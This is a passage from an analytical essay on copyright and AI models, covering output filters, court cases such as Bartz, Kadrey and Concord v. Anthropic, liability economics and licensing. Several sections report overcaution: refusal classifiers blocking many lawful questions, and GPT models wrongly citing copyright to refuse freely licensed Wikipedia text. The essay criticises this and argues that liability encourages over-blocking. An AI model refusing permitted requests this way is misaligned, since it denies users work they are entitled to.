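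Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, measured the longest exact match that survived each safeguard in two collections of news text:

| Safeguard | First collection, in characters | Second collection, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 314 |
| Instruction telling the model not to copy | 542 | 575 |
| Blocking listed word sequences | 73 | 164 |
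| Detecting and rewriting matches | 54 | 50 |

The instruction did not shorten the worst match, and in the second collection the worst match was longer with the instruction than without it. Blocking worked much better, but it lowered scores on factual questions about the articles from 47.9% to 45.0% in the first collection. A blocking filter rejects the word that would complete a listed sequence, so the model has to produce a different one. This can garble a name or a standard phrase that anyone may use, and the model may then go back to reproducing the original text.

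Zhang and colleagues' own method has a second model reword the matching parts, and refuses to answer if a long match remains. It kept almost all the factual accuracy, scoring 47.8%, but it guarantees only that no long exact quotation gets through. A filter that rewrites a short story sentence by sentence could still turn a plain copy into an unauthorised adaptation. *SCOPE* (2025) also notes that paraphrases and minor edits can get past a filter that blocks word sequences.

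In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested defences against paraphrase as well as exact copying. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorised five out-of-copyright novels, then asked it to continue passages, describe scenes and answer factual questions about the stories. Without a defence, the model reproduced an average of 26.3% of the reference text when asked to continue a passage.

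Further training that rewarded refusals cut this to 0.2%, but 58% of answers to factual questions then fell into repetitive loops. On a second model the figure was 10% to 14%. Another defence used a classifier, a program that examined the model's internal state before it answered and refused if copying seemed likely. In development tests, it caught 87% of the requests it was supposed to block and wrongly flagged 11.3% of factual questions.

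In the main test, the classifier refused 84% of the requests to describe a scene. Only one of the 200 responses was close enough to the book to count as a paraphrase leak, mostly because the classifier refused so many requests. Some of those refusals would probably be mistakes in practice. The researchers treated "Describe Jonathan Harker's first encounter with Count Dracula at the castle" as a request to block, but a short description in new words may convey little more than plot, and a student could have a lawful reason to ask for one.

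Even a modest error rate can block many lawful questions when most requests are lawful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions about a protected novel are attempts to get its text. At the rates above, the classifier would stop 87 of the attempts and refuse about 1,120 lawful questions, or about 13 for every attempt it stopped. A developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more attempts at copying.

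*SCOPE* found a similar trade-off with a different defence. Doubling the defence's strength raised the score for reduced copying from 68.5% to 72.5%, but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.1% to 57.9%.

Wrongful refusals also occur in commercial products. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat Wikipedia text, which anyone may reuse under a free licence. A safeguard for models that read images did better in *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), refusing none of 80 requests about uncopyrighted material and none of 80 lawful requests about copyrighted works. But these samples are small. A filter that wrongly refused 3% of lawful requests would still have about a 9% chance of refusing none in a sample of 80.

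### The output evidence in Bartz and Kadrey

Memorisation alone did not defeat Anthropic's fair use defence for training in *Bartz*, where the plaintiffs alleged no infringing outputs. Anthropic used software to filter the model's outputs before they reached the public, which Judge Alsup compared to the snippet limits in *Google Books*. He added that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed.

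In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria found from test results that Llama would not reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when experts used prompts designed to extract the text. This helped Meta on market harm, because nobody could use Llama to read the books instead of buying them.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of plaintiffs had compelling evidence of infringing outputs. Both rulings therefore leave room for a different result if plaintiffs bring better evidence. Coates was one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, and Cooper and colleagues found, using longer prompts, that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. This does not contradict Chhabria's finding, because each test stopped after 50 tokens. To challenge that finding, Coates would have to show that the model can produce long continuous stretches of his book, as it did with *Harry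 Potter*. Kadrey would probably gain nothing from the same test on *Sandman Slim*.

### Song lyrics and Anthropic's guardrails

Outputs matter much more in *Concord v. Anthropic*, which the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought in 2023. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against lyric outputs and apply them to new models. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic had already infringed.

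In March 2026 the music publishers suing Anthropic moved for partial summary judgment on the lyrics to 499 songs. They argued that both the training and the outputs infringed, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). In its own motion in April, Anthropic said it had trained on the lyrics along with billions of other texts. It argued that this was fair use and that users cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

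Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers replied in a brief that this statement defeated the company's fair use defence, and that Claude's lyric outputs showed why it had copied the songs (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic answered that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that it had collected lyrics only as a byproduct (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026).

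Anthropic's answer fits Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, where a developer that needed a huge number of books did not have to justify each one. But outputs are also evidence of purpose. If Claude regularly supplied lyrics to people who asked for them, it did some of what a lyrics website does, and the publishers could argue that its purpose was close to theirs.

At a hearing on October 21, 2026, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence, saying that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asking how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She was more critical on October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. News coverage showed no fair use ruling by early December. Law360's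 *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4 a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend them. Those claims appear to belong to the publishers' second suit.

Lee's question about categories matters because the analysis depends on what the user requested and received, which a single count of "lyric outputs" would obscure. Someone who asks for the words of a named song gets a direct substitute for a licensed copy, though Anthropic can argue that the user caused the copying. That argument is much weaker if someone asks for a new song about heartbreak and receives two verses of an old one. A blend of two existing songs might be transformative or an unauthorised adaptation. Lyrics that copy nothing protected could hurt the publishers only through market dilution.

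### Should adversarial prompts count?

Defendants object that ordinary customers do not use chatbots the way the extraction researchers did. The strength of that objection depends on what the copyright owner is trying to prove.

When a copyright owner claims that an output infringes, the prompt helps show who is responsible for the copy. Cooper and colleagues think the case against the developer is stronger if a simple request produces the text, and weaker if the user, perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing result. On that view, a small amount of text from a simple request would help the owner more than a whole novel from an elaborate attack.

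A rare output can still occur often in a popular product. If a million users each entered the opening of a passage that the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing, it would produce about 1,000 copies. But few users are likely to type the exact words that come before a memorised passage, so the calculation is of little use without evidence from real conversations.

Fair use for training raises a different question, mainly whether the product replaces the book. Ordinary use seems the better measure of that. A reader who could buy a *Harry Potter* novel has no reason to pay about $120 to extract it from a chatbot, and Cooper and colleagues concede that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". Sag cites their study in the part of his brief where he argues for judging outputs under realistic conditions.

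Courts still have reason to consider adversarial tests. In *Google Books*, the plaintiffs' failure to get around the snippet limits helped Google. If a developer wants similar credit for its filter, a successful attempt to get around that filter should count against it. The court also credited Google for protecting its scans from hackers, but an attacker may be able to recover text from a language model through the product itself.

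Adversarial prompting matters least when the copyright owner claims that the weights contain a copy, because a passage that appears only after a difficult attack was already in the model before the attack. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues disagree, arguing that extraction depends too much on the prompt to prove that the model contains the text. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system has to infer the picture from the scan, whereas the model generates the passage itself. Their reply is convincing when the prompt supplies only a few words and the model returns thousands, but it would be much less so if the tester had typed in most of the text.

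### Whether the weights contain a copy

American courts have rejected claims that a model is an adaptation of everything it trained on, but they have not decided whether its weights contain a copy of the works it memorised. Two European courts reached different answers to that question in November 2025.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. A regional court in Munich held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the outputs infringed too. Lemley and Cooper report that the decision is under appeal. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. According to the judgment, the model's weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images.

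The decisions involved different laws, models and evidence, so both could be right on their facts. A language model may have retained a famous lyric that users can retrieve with a simple request, while an image model may have retained almost nothing of a particular photograph. But the absence of stored pixels generally proves little, since a compressed image file does not list every pixel of the original either and is still a copy. It is more useful to test whether someone can recover the work from the model.

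Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will ask that question. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, formerly represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Copyright Act requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B, which can produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* by a repeatable process, contains a copy of that book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

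The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper doubt that the weights contain a copy of such a work, because the same reasoning might imply that they also contain every other text the model could generate. Nobody says that a word processor contains *Hamlet* just because a user could type it, but a word processor also does not make *Hamlet* any likelier than gibberish. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing 50 exact tokens has retained something specific, because that chance is at least a trillion times what Cooper and colleagues found for novels the models had not seen. A court may still decide that what the model retained is not stable enough to count as a copy.

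A finding that the weights contain a copy would be most serious for developers that release them, because every download would reproduce the memorised books. These developers could still argue fair use, but they could not rely on their chatbots' filters, because people who download the weights can run them without those filters. Deduplicating the training data would protect developers better, since text that the model never memorised is not in the weights.

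## Economic theory of how liability changes a developer's choices

Economic theory predicts that a company will deduplicate training data, filter outputs and buy books lawfully only while these precautions save it more than they cost. This is difficult to calculate for AI training because the largest liability may be zero or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on how a judge rules on fair use.

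### The standard model of accidents

In the standard economic model of accidents, a company decides how much to spend on precautions, and each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before. The best amount for society is the point at which one more dollar of precaution prevents only one more dollar of expected harm. In this invented example, a chatbot sometimes prints protected text:

| Spending on a filter | Expected harm to copyright owners | Total |
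|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $6 million | $7 million |
| $2 million | $4.5 million | $6.5 million |
| $3 million | $4 million | $7 million |

Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm it causes. Its costs then equal the totals in the last column, so it spends $2 million on a filter. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require the $2 million filter, the developer will buy it and owe nothing more, and the owners will bear the remaining $4.5 million of harm. With immunity the developer has no legal reason to buy any filter.

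The developer chooses the same filter here under strict liability and negligence, but charges different prices. A strictly liable developer has to recover the $4.5 million from its customers, so the chatbot costs more and people use it less. Judges also have more to do under negligence, because they have to work out which filter is worth its cost, whereas under strict liability they only have to measure the harm.

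Direct infringers are strictly liable under copyright law, but fair use adds something like a negligence standard. For example, Google's snippet limits and computer security helped its book scanning qualify as fair use. A precaution can therefore reduce a developer's liability for copies it has already made, as well as prevent new ones. The economic model of accidents fits copying imperfectly because, unlike a car crash, copying a book for training may harm no one and improve a useful product. The model also leaves out how authors respond when they expect to earn less.

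### Expected cost for three developers

A simple formula captures the main trade-offs. Let q be the chance that the fair use defence succeeds, N the number of registered works copied, and d the damages per work. Let m be the expected number of infringing outputs, h the cost of each, and C the cost of precautions. The developer's expected cost is:

(1 − q) × N × d + m × h + C

In this example with invented numbers, three developers each train on the same 100,000 registered books. Damages would be $3,000 per book, and each infringing output costs the developer $1,000.

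| | Pirated copies, no filter | Purchased copies, filter | Licensed copies, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that fair use succeeds | 30% | 80% | Not needed |
| Expected liability for acquisition and training | $210 million | $60 million | $0 |
| Infringing outputs | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected liability for outputs | $20 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Precautions and licences | $0 | $10 million | $110 million |
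| Expected cost | $230 million | $71 million | $111 million |

The filter costs $5 million, buying and scanning the books costs $5 million, and negotiating the licences costs $5 million. The licence fee is $1,000 per book.

The 30% figure assumes that the developer has a 75% chance of justifying the training and a 40% chance of justifying the downloads, and that the two rulings are independent (75% × 40% = 30%). The developer owes one award per book if it loses on either, so it has to win both. Buying the books costs $5 million and removes the download problem, which raises the chance to 75% and saves an expected $135 million. The filter then adds five percentage points, which saves an expected $15 million, and saves another $19 million on outputs.

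A filter is worth less to a developer with pirated books. It would raise that developer's overall chance of winning only from 30% to 32%, because the downloads would probably still defeat its defence. The benefit of buying books also depends on the judge. Judge Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of its training, and lawful copies would improve the odds much less before a judge who took that view than they do here.

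The formula also gives the most a developer would pay for a licence. The developer with purchased copies faces an expected liability of $600 per book, which is 20% of $3,000. Its other costs match those of the licensed developer, so it would pay up to $600 per book for a licence, but not $1,000. If its chance of winning fell to 60%, the maximum would rise to $1,200. A ruling in one case can therefore change what other developers will pay for licences, even if nobody sues them.

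Expected cost leaves out risk. The $60 million is a one in five chance of losing $300 million, and a company that could not survive such a loss might pay more than $600 per book to avoid it. A start-up with $50 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10 million. It therefore has less reason to take care than a richer company in the same legal position.

### Damages that do not match the harm

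In the accident model, damages should equal the harm, increased to account for the chance that the wrongdoer escapes liability. If copyright owners caught one infringer in 50, damages of 50 times the harm would give the right incentive. The statutory minimum of $750 would then be right for pirating a $15 book, but it looks excessive for a developer that owners can easily identify and sue.

Awards can far exceed the minimum. In *Cox*, the suit against an internet provider whose subscribers shared pirated songs, a jury awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion, as Ochoa recounts. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages, and the Supreme Court later rejected liability altogether.

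Per-work awards also give developers odd reasons to prefer some books to others. A novel the model can reproduce counts the same as one it barely retained, so the first term of the formula gives developers no reason to remove duplicate copies of the novel most at risk of being memorized. An unregistered book carries no statutory damages, however much its author loses. Once the possible award exceeds everything a company owns, pirating another 100,000 books does not increase what it can be made to pay.

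A jump in q at a particular level of care also distorts developers' choices. Suppose courts excused training only when a filter caught at least 95% of long matches. A developer at 94% would pay a great deal for one more point, while one at 96% would gain little from improving. If nobody knew where the threshold was, cautious companies would take more care than it required, and those that thought they could not reach it might not try.

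### Blocking too much and testing too little

A developer pays for infringing outputs but bears little of the loss to users when a filter refuses a lawful request. Suppose a reviewer asks a chatbot for a paragraph to quote, and the developer estimates a 1% chance that answering would infringe and cost it $1,000. Its expected cost of answering is $10, while it earns perhaps a fraction of a cent. The developer will therefore refuse, even though the quotation is probably lawful.

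Competition limits over-blocking, because customers may leave a chatbot that refuses too often. Some filters do block lawful requests in tests, but those tests cannot show whether developers chose stricter settings because of liability. The economic model predicts that liability leads to over-blocking, but this has not been established for copyright suits.

The model also predicts that developers will sometimes avoid testing for memorisation. A test can show which books to remove or filter, but it also creates records that copyright owners may obtain in a lawsuit and use to help prove wilful infringement. Testing is probably worthwhile for the developer if the fix is cheap, but not testing may cost less if the fix means retraining a large model and no owner is looking for the problem.

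Disclosing the training data carries a similar risk. The formula assumes that owners will sue, but they may never learn that a developer copied their books. If the chance of a suit were 30%, the first developer's expected liability for training would fall from $210 million to $63 million. Publishing a list of the pirated books would eliminate that saving.

The law can make secrecy riskier for developers. They have to prove fair use, so a developer that never tested its filter may have little evidence to offer. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), the European Parliament urged the European Commission on March 10, 2026 to go further, with full transparency about training and a rebuttable presumption of infringement against developers that did not comply. Developers could then no longer protect themselves by withholding information.

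A bill introduced in the US House in April 2024 would have required developers to give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works they had used. Brookings, a research institute, considers such bills premature while the fair use question is open. The objection is reasonable if the bills' only purpose is to collect payment for training. But copyright owners would still need the information to bring claims over pirated sources or memorised text, and those claims could survive a ruling that training is fair use.

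### Large companies and open weights

Many precautions cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $5 million filter costs one cent per user for a service with 500 million users, and $50 per user for a service with 100,000. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) says that well-funded companies can mix licensing with fair use litigation, while a duty to license everything could cost "millions if not billions of dollars". Very small companies have less to lose, as in the bankruptcy example. Companies that are rich enough to be worth suing but too small to spread the costs may be worst off.

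Developers that release their weights can't rely on filters, so they have to reduce memorisation before release. Some also make users agree not to share infringing material. Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, doubt that such terms change liability much. They cite the case of LimeWire, a file-sharing company that made users tick a box promising not to infringe. The court did not regard this as a meaningful effort to prevent infringement. The terms still let a developer withdraw a user's permission to use the model, if it can afford to enforce them.

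If only the companies that deploy open models are liable for outputs, the original developer has too little reason to deduplicate the training data, even though it is best able to do so. If the developer is liable for everything others do with its weights, it may stop releasing them. A sensible compromise would make the developer liable for what the model has memorised and the deployer liable for failing to filter it, but courts would need to separate the two causes.

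### *Cox v. Sony* and the motive to filter

*Cox* shows how little a service has to do about its users' infringement to avoid contributory liability. Over two years, music companies sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices. Cox had a 13-strike policy and terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The Supreme Court still ruled for Cox because the company had neither induced the infringement nor sold a service tailored to it.

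The earlier law was closer to negligence because it weighed an easy precaution against a known harm. In the 2007 *Perfect 10* case over image search, the Ninth Circuit said a computer operator could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against further damage. *Cox* seems to replace that rule with near-immunity from contributory claims for any general-purpose service that doesn't encourage infringement. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the rule, objected that internet providers would now face no realistic prospect of secondary liability whether or not they acted against infringers.

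A missing filter can still be evidence of intent. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court relied partly on two file-sharing companies' failure to develop filtering tools, but said this would not have been enough alone. It also had evidence that the companies were courting users of Napster, an earlier piracy service. The image generator Midjourney has invoked *Cox* to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios say *Cox* does not bar claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

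*Cox* also did not formally change vicarious liability. AI companies have more control over their models' outputs than Cox had over its subscribers' files, so copyright owners may find it easier to prove control. They would also have to prove a direct financial benefit. The Fourth Circuit had found none in *Cox*, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A company that charges a flat subscription for its chatbot could make the same argument, but one that charges by the word or sells advertising would find it harder. Ochoa expects some lower courts to find a financial benefit in advertising, though he thinks an honest reading of *Cox* should make vicarious claims against internet providers equally difficult.

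Direct liability may matter most, because it does not require intent. Perplexity, an AI search company, has argued in CNN's suit that it cannot be liable for automated answers to user prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. If courts accept that argument, copyright owners will have to rely on secondary liability for most outputs. But there is good reason to treat AI companies differently from Cox, which carried files its subscribers chose, because an AI company builds the system that produces the text.

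In the worked example, suppose *Cox* leaves the company with purchased books liable for only one infringing output in five. The filter's saving on outputs falls from $19 million to $3.8 million, which is less than its $5 million cost. The company would still buy the filter, because the filter also saves $15 million by strengthening the fair use defence. That saving disappears if courts hold that training is fair with or without a filter, or if the company licenses all its books. A licensed developer might then drop its filter unless the licence required one.

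Leaving liability with users would put it on people who often can't prevent the harm. Cohen (2025) points out in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that users have no feasible general way to tell whether an output infringes. If a user asks a chatbot for a new song and it outputs an old one, the developer is much better placed than the user to catch the mistake.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified precautions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act offers one to websites that host users' material, if they remove infringing items on notice and have a policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. A safe harbour works like a negligence rule whose standard is set in advance, so companies need not guess how much care a judge will require.

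Henderson and colleagues doubt that the existing safe harbour covers generated text, because the safe harbour protects material stored at a user's direction. They cite a case in which a court was unconvinced that Amazon qualified when its own algorithms had selected the infringing material. A developer also cannot simply delete one book from a model's weights, so in practice it would probably add the book to an output filter. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the law could offer a safe harbour to developers that use strong technical safeguards.

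Companies have more reason to join a safe harbour when they face greater liability outside it. Sotomayor thought *Cox* had made the existing safe harbour obsolete for internet providers. Ochoa expects hosting companies to keep following it because they still face direct and vicarious claims. AI companies are probably in the same position as hosting companies for now, but they would have less reason to join a safe harbour if Perplexity's argument succeeded.

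A badly designed safe harbour would also reward over-blocking. If a developer lost protection when its filter missed a copied page, but not when it refused a lawful quotation, the developer would set the filter as strictly as customers would tolerate. Testing for wrongful refusals as well would reduce that problem. Congress would also have to keep the standard up to date, or developers would go on buying the filter named in the rules after better ones appeared.

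*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions a broader argument for moving regulatory attention from training to outputs. That shift would remove the first term of the formula and leave m × h + C. Developers could then train freely, but their motive to filter would depend entirely on output liability, which *Cox* may have reduced. Authors who lose sales to new, non-infringing books would also receive nothing.

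### Near access-freeness

To prove infringement, an owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn these two elements into a mathematical test. They compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. The real model is near access-free if, for any prompt, it is not much likelier than the safe model to produce any particular output. For a work c and a prompt x, this implies:

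chance that the real model copies c ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model copies c

A smaller k gives stronger protection. If k is 10, the multiplier is 1,024. If a safe model has a one in a trillion chance of producing something similar to a novel, the real model's chance is then at most about one in a billion.

One way to meet the test is to split the data in two, so that each protected work falls in only one half, and train a model on each half. The two models are then combined into one that favours outputs to which both assign a fairly high probability. A passage that only one model has memorised gets little weight, because the other would almost never produce it. The multiplier depends on how much the two models' probabilities overlap. If half overlaps, the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy a work as the safe model, which was trained without it, and if only 1% overlaps, it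 is at most 100 times as likely.

Cohen shows that the guarantee does not rule out verbatim copying. Because it covers one prompt at a time, a user could recover a work in small pieces over many prompts. Cohen also proves that a model can pass the test and still reproduce a work when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. The proof uses a specially built training method, so it does not show that ordinary models would fail this way. Cohen accepts that the test may provide useful protection in practice.

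There is also a legal objection. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, argue that a copier cannot escape liability by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same work from elsewhere. And splitting the data works only if no passage appears in both halves, which is hard to ensure for famous books that many websites quote.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which protects users who do not cause the copying themselves. It compares the real model with a "clean room" model, trained after the developer has removed the disputed work and everything derived from it. If a user would be very unlikely to copy the work with the clean-room model, the guarantee requires that the same user also be unlikely to copy it with the real one. Someone who pastes in half a poem and asks for light edits gets no protection, because the result would resemble the poem with either model.

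Cohen proves that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one item can influence a model, provides this guarantee if the developer has first removed duplicated copyrighted material. That requirement is again the main practical obstacle. Both guarantees would help a developer show that m is small and could give judges a measurable standard of care, but neither makes it lawful to download the books or train on them.

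### Paying for harm after it appears

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, models one AI developer and a very large number of content owners, with too many works for anyone to negotiate licences in advance. After the AI model is launched, each owner learns her "leakage", which is the chance that an AI user can get her content without buying it. Gans compares three rules.

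Under full copyright, damages are so high that the developer trains on none of the content. Owners invest the most in quality, but the AI is worse. With no copyright protection the developer trains on everything, and owners invest less because they expect leakage. Let L be the average leakage and γ a measure of how much the content reduces the cost of building a good model. In Gans's worked version, having no protection is better for society if:

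γ > L² ÷ (2 × (1 − L))

The required value is about 0.006 when leakage averages 10%, 0.25 at 50%, and 1.6 at 80%. Free use is therefore easy to justify when leakage is rare, but becomes much harder to justify as leakage increases.

The third rule lets the developer train on everything but makes it pay lost profits to owners whose leakage exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold compensates more owners. With a threshold of zero, owners have the same incentive to invest as under full copyright, while the developer still gets all the data. Gans compares this to taxing a harmful activity instead of banning it. The rule works only if the developer remains profitable after paying.

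This improves on statutory damages because payment depends on the harm to each owner. But that harm has to be measured, which Gans acknowledges may be expensive. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not show that Llama had reduced their sales. Gans also assumes that demand for AI does not affect demand for the originals except through leakage. In the model, a reader who prefers a new AI-generated romance to one written by a human causes no loss, so the model cannot settle the argument over market dilution.

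The assumption that nobody can negotiate is also too strong for some works, since publishers and news companies sell training licences. Gans says his companion paper found that copyright protection can be desirable when negotiation is possible, especially if the parties negotiate before training. The case for payment after the fact is therefore strongest for works whose owners are hard to find or too numerous to bargain with.

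### Compulsory licences and payment for training

Under a compulsory licence, a developer may use a work without the owner's consent if it pays a fee set by law or by a public body. In the formula, a fixed payment for each book replaces the uncertain outcome of a fair use defence. A fee below $600 would be less than the expected liability of the developer that purchased its books. The owners might also accept somewhat less than $600, because they would avoid legal costs and the risk of getting nothing.

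The fairness argument for paying creators is separate from the incentive argument. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) ask whether creators will share in the value that models derive from their work, and note that artists with a distinctive style may be unable to compete with cheap imitations.

Collective licensing would let one organisation negotiate for many copyright owners and distribute the payments to them. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts that this would reduce transaction costs but expects significant hurdles. Sag argues that the system used for music does not transfer to language models. One difference is that a radio station knows which songs it has played, while a chatbot company usually can't tell which novels contributed to an answer. Paying the same amount for every book would be simple, but someone who wrote many careless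 books would receive more than someone who wrote one excellent book.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying copyright owners according to the measured contribution of their works. They use cooperative game theory, which divides a joint gain according to what each participant adds. Suppose one gardening guide would improve a model by 6 units, another by 4, and both together by 8 because their content overlaps. The first guide adds 6 if it is used alone and 4 if it is added after the second, so it is credited with the average, 5. The second is credited with 3. In experiments, the method identified the most relevant sources for generated artworks. Applying it to millions of books would require rough approximations, which owners would have reason to dispute.

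ProMarket notes that the practicality of licensing may influence whether courts find training fair. Each voluntary deal a developer signs could therefore become evidence against its own fair use defence. A developer might refuse a reasonable price for one collection because it feared having to pay for all the others. A compulsory licence might avoid this problem.

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, find that even strong property rights and easy bargaining would leave creators with too little incentive to produce new work. In their model, one AI company buys content from many creators whose work partly overlaps. In the gardening example, the second guide is worth only 2 units to the company instead of 4 once it has the first, and each seller knows that the other may sell, so prices fall. They fall further the more similar the works are. The company also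 prefers representative content to highly original work, which gives creators an incentive to write alike, and the model suggests that this eventually makes the AI worse too.

They propose an intermediary that would coordinate sales and divide the royalties, though they describe the design as preliminary. An organisation that raised prices on behalf of competing authors would need careful supervision under competition law. The model also assumes that each work is an imperfect attempt at the one best answer to a user's question. This assumption fits gardening advice better than novels, which readers often value for their differences from one another.

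Paying creators for training data can also shift their income from sales of their work to training payments. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells both creators' work and AI images trained on it. If the platform does not pay for training, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she doesn't leave and take her data with her. If it must share its AI revenue, she will stay even when nobody buys her pictures, so the platform raises their price and sells customers AI images instead.

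In this model, both creators earn more when the platform pays, and total economic benefit rises, but consumers and the platform are worse off. The weaker creator ends up only supplying training data, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. The result depends on the platform setting the price of human work and losing the data when a creator leaves. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, and a novelist cannot withdraw a book from a model that has already trained on it. The prediction is therefore more relevant to picture and music marketplaces than to the developers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

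## What developers have done under the threat of liability

Since 2021, AI developers have begun to buy books they once pirated, license news and music, filter outputs and promise to cover their customers' legal costs. Court records and settlement terms tie a few of these changes directly to legal risk. The timing of most of the others is consistent with that cause, but the wish for better data, pressure from customers and new regulation could also explain them.

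### Why Anthropic started buying books

Anthropic's record is unusually detailed because the *Bartz* suit exposed its internal messages. Co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from the shadow library LibGen that June. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and then began buying print books in bulk.

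This is good evidence that liability changed a developer's conduct, because the company gave the law as its reason. Andrea Bartz and her fellow authors did not sue until August 2024, six months after the company hired Turvey. By then other authors had sued OpenAI and Meta, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over lyrics, but no court had ruled on whether training a generative model was fair use, so the company apparently acted on the risk of losing alone.

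Anthropic wanted books because it had concluded that they were the most cost-effective way to build a leading model, and its engineers prized "good writing" that an editor would approve of. Legal risk explains only why the company started paying for them. Even after its doubts began, Anthropic kept the pirated files, which later cost it $1.5 billion.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Judge Alsup certified a class of book owners in July 2025 and set a trial for December. Anthropic and the authors agreed on the outline of a settlement in August. Two technology trade groups argued that class certification and statutory damages had put overwhelming pressure on the company, according to eWeek's *Anthropic and Authors Settle Landmark AI Copyright Case*. The potential damages support their argument. With 482,460 works on the final list, the ordinary minimum award would have been about $362 million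 and the maximum for wilful infringement about $72 billion.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) has these main terms:

| Subject | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Payment | $1.5 billion in four instalments, the last due within two years of preliminary approval |
| Claims the owners gave up | Past downloading, scanning, storage and training involving the listed books, up to August 25, 2025 |
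| Claims they kept | Anything about outputs, later conduct or books not on the list |
| Pirated files | Anthropic destroys the files from both shadow libraries, and all copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment |
| Scanned books | Anthropic keeps them |
| Future training | No licence |

The payment comes to about $3,109 for each listed work, before fees and expenses. The list has far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, partly because of duplicates, such as the five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The class also excluded any book whose owner had not registered the copyright in time. Those owners received nothing, but they can still sue.

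The settlement ends Anthropic's liability for acquiring and training on the listed books, but not its liability for outputs, so Anthropic has as much reason to filter outputs as before. It must also buy or license any further books it wants, or risk another suit.

The duty to destroy files does not extend to models. One class member wanted the court to order the models deleted, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, held that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two shadow libraries was in the training data for its commercially released language models. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both libraries. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3.

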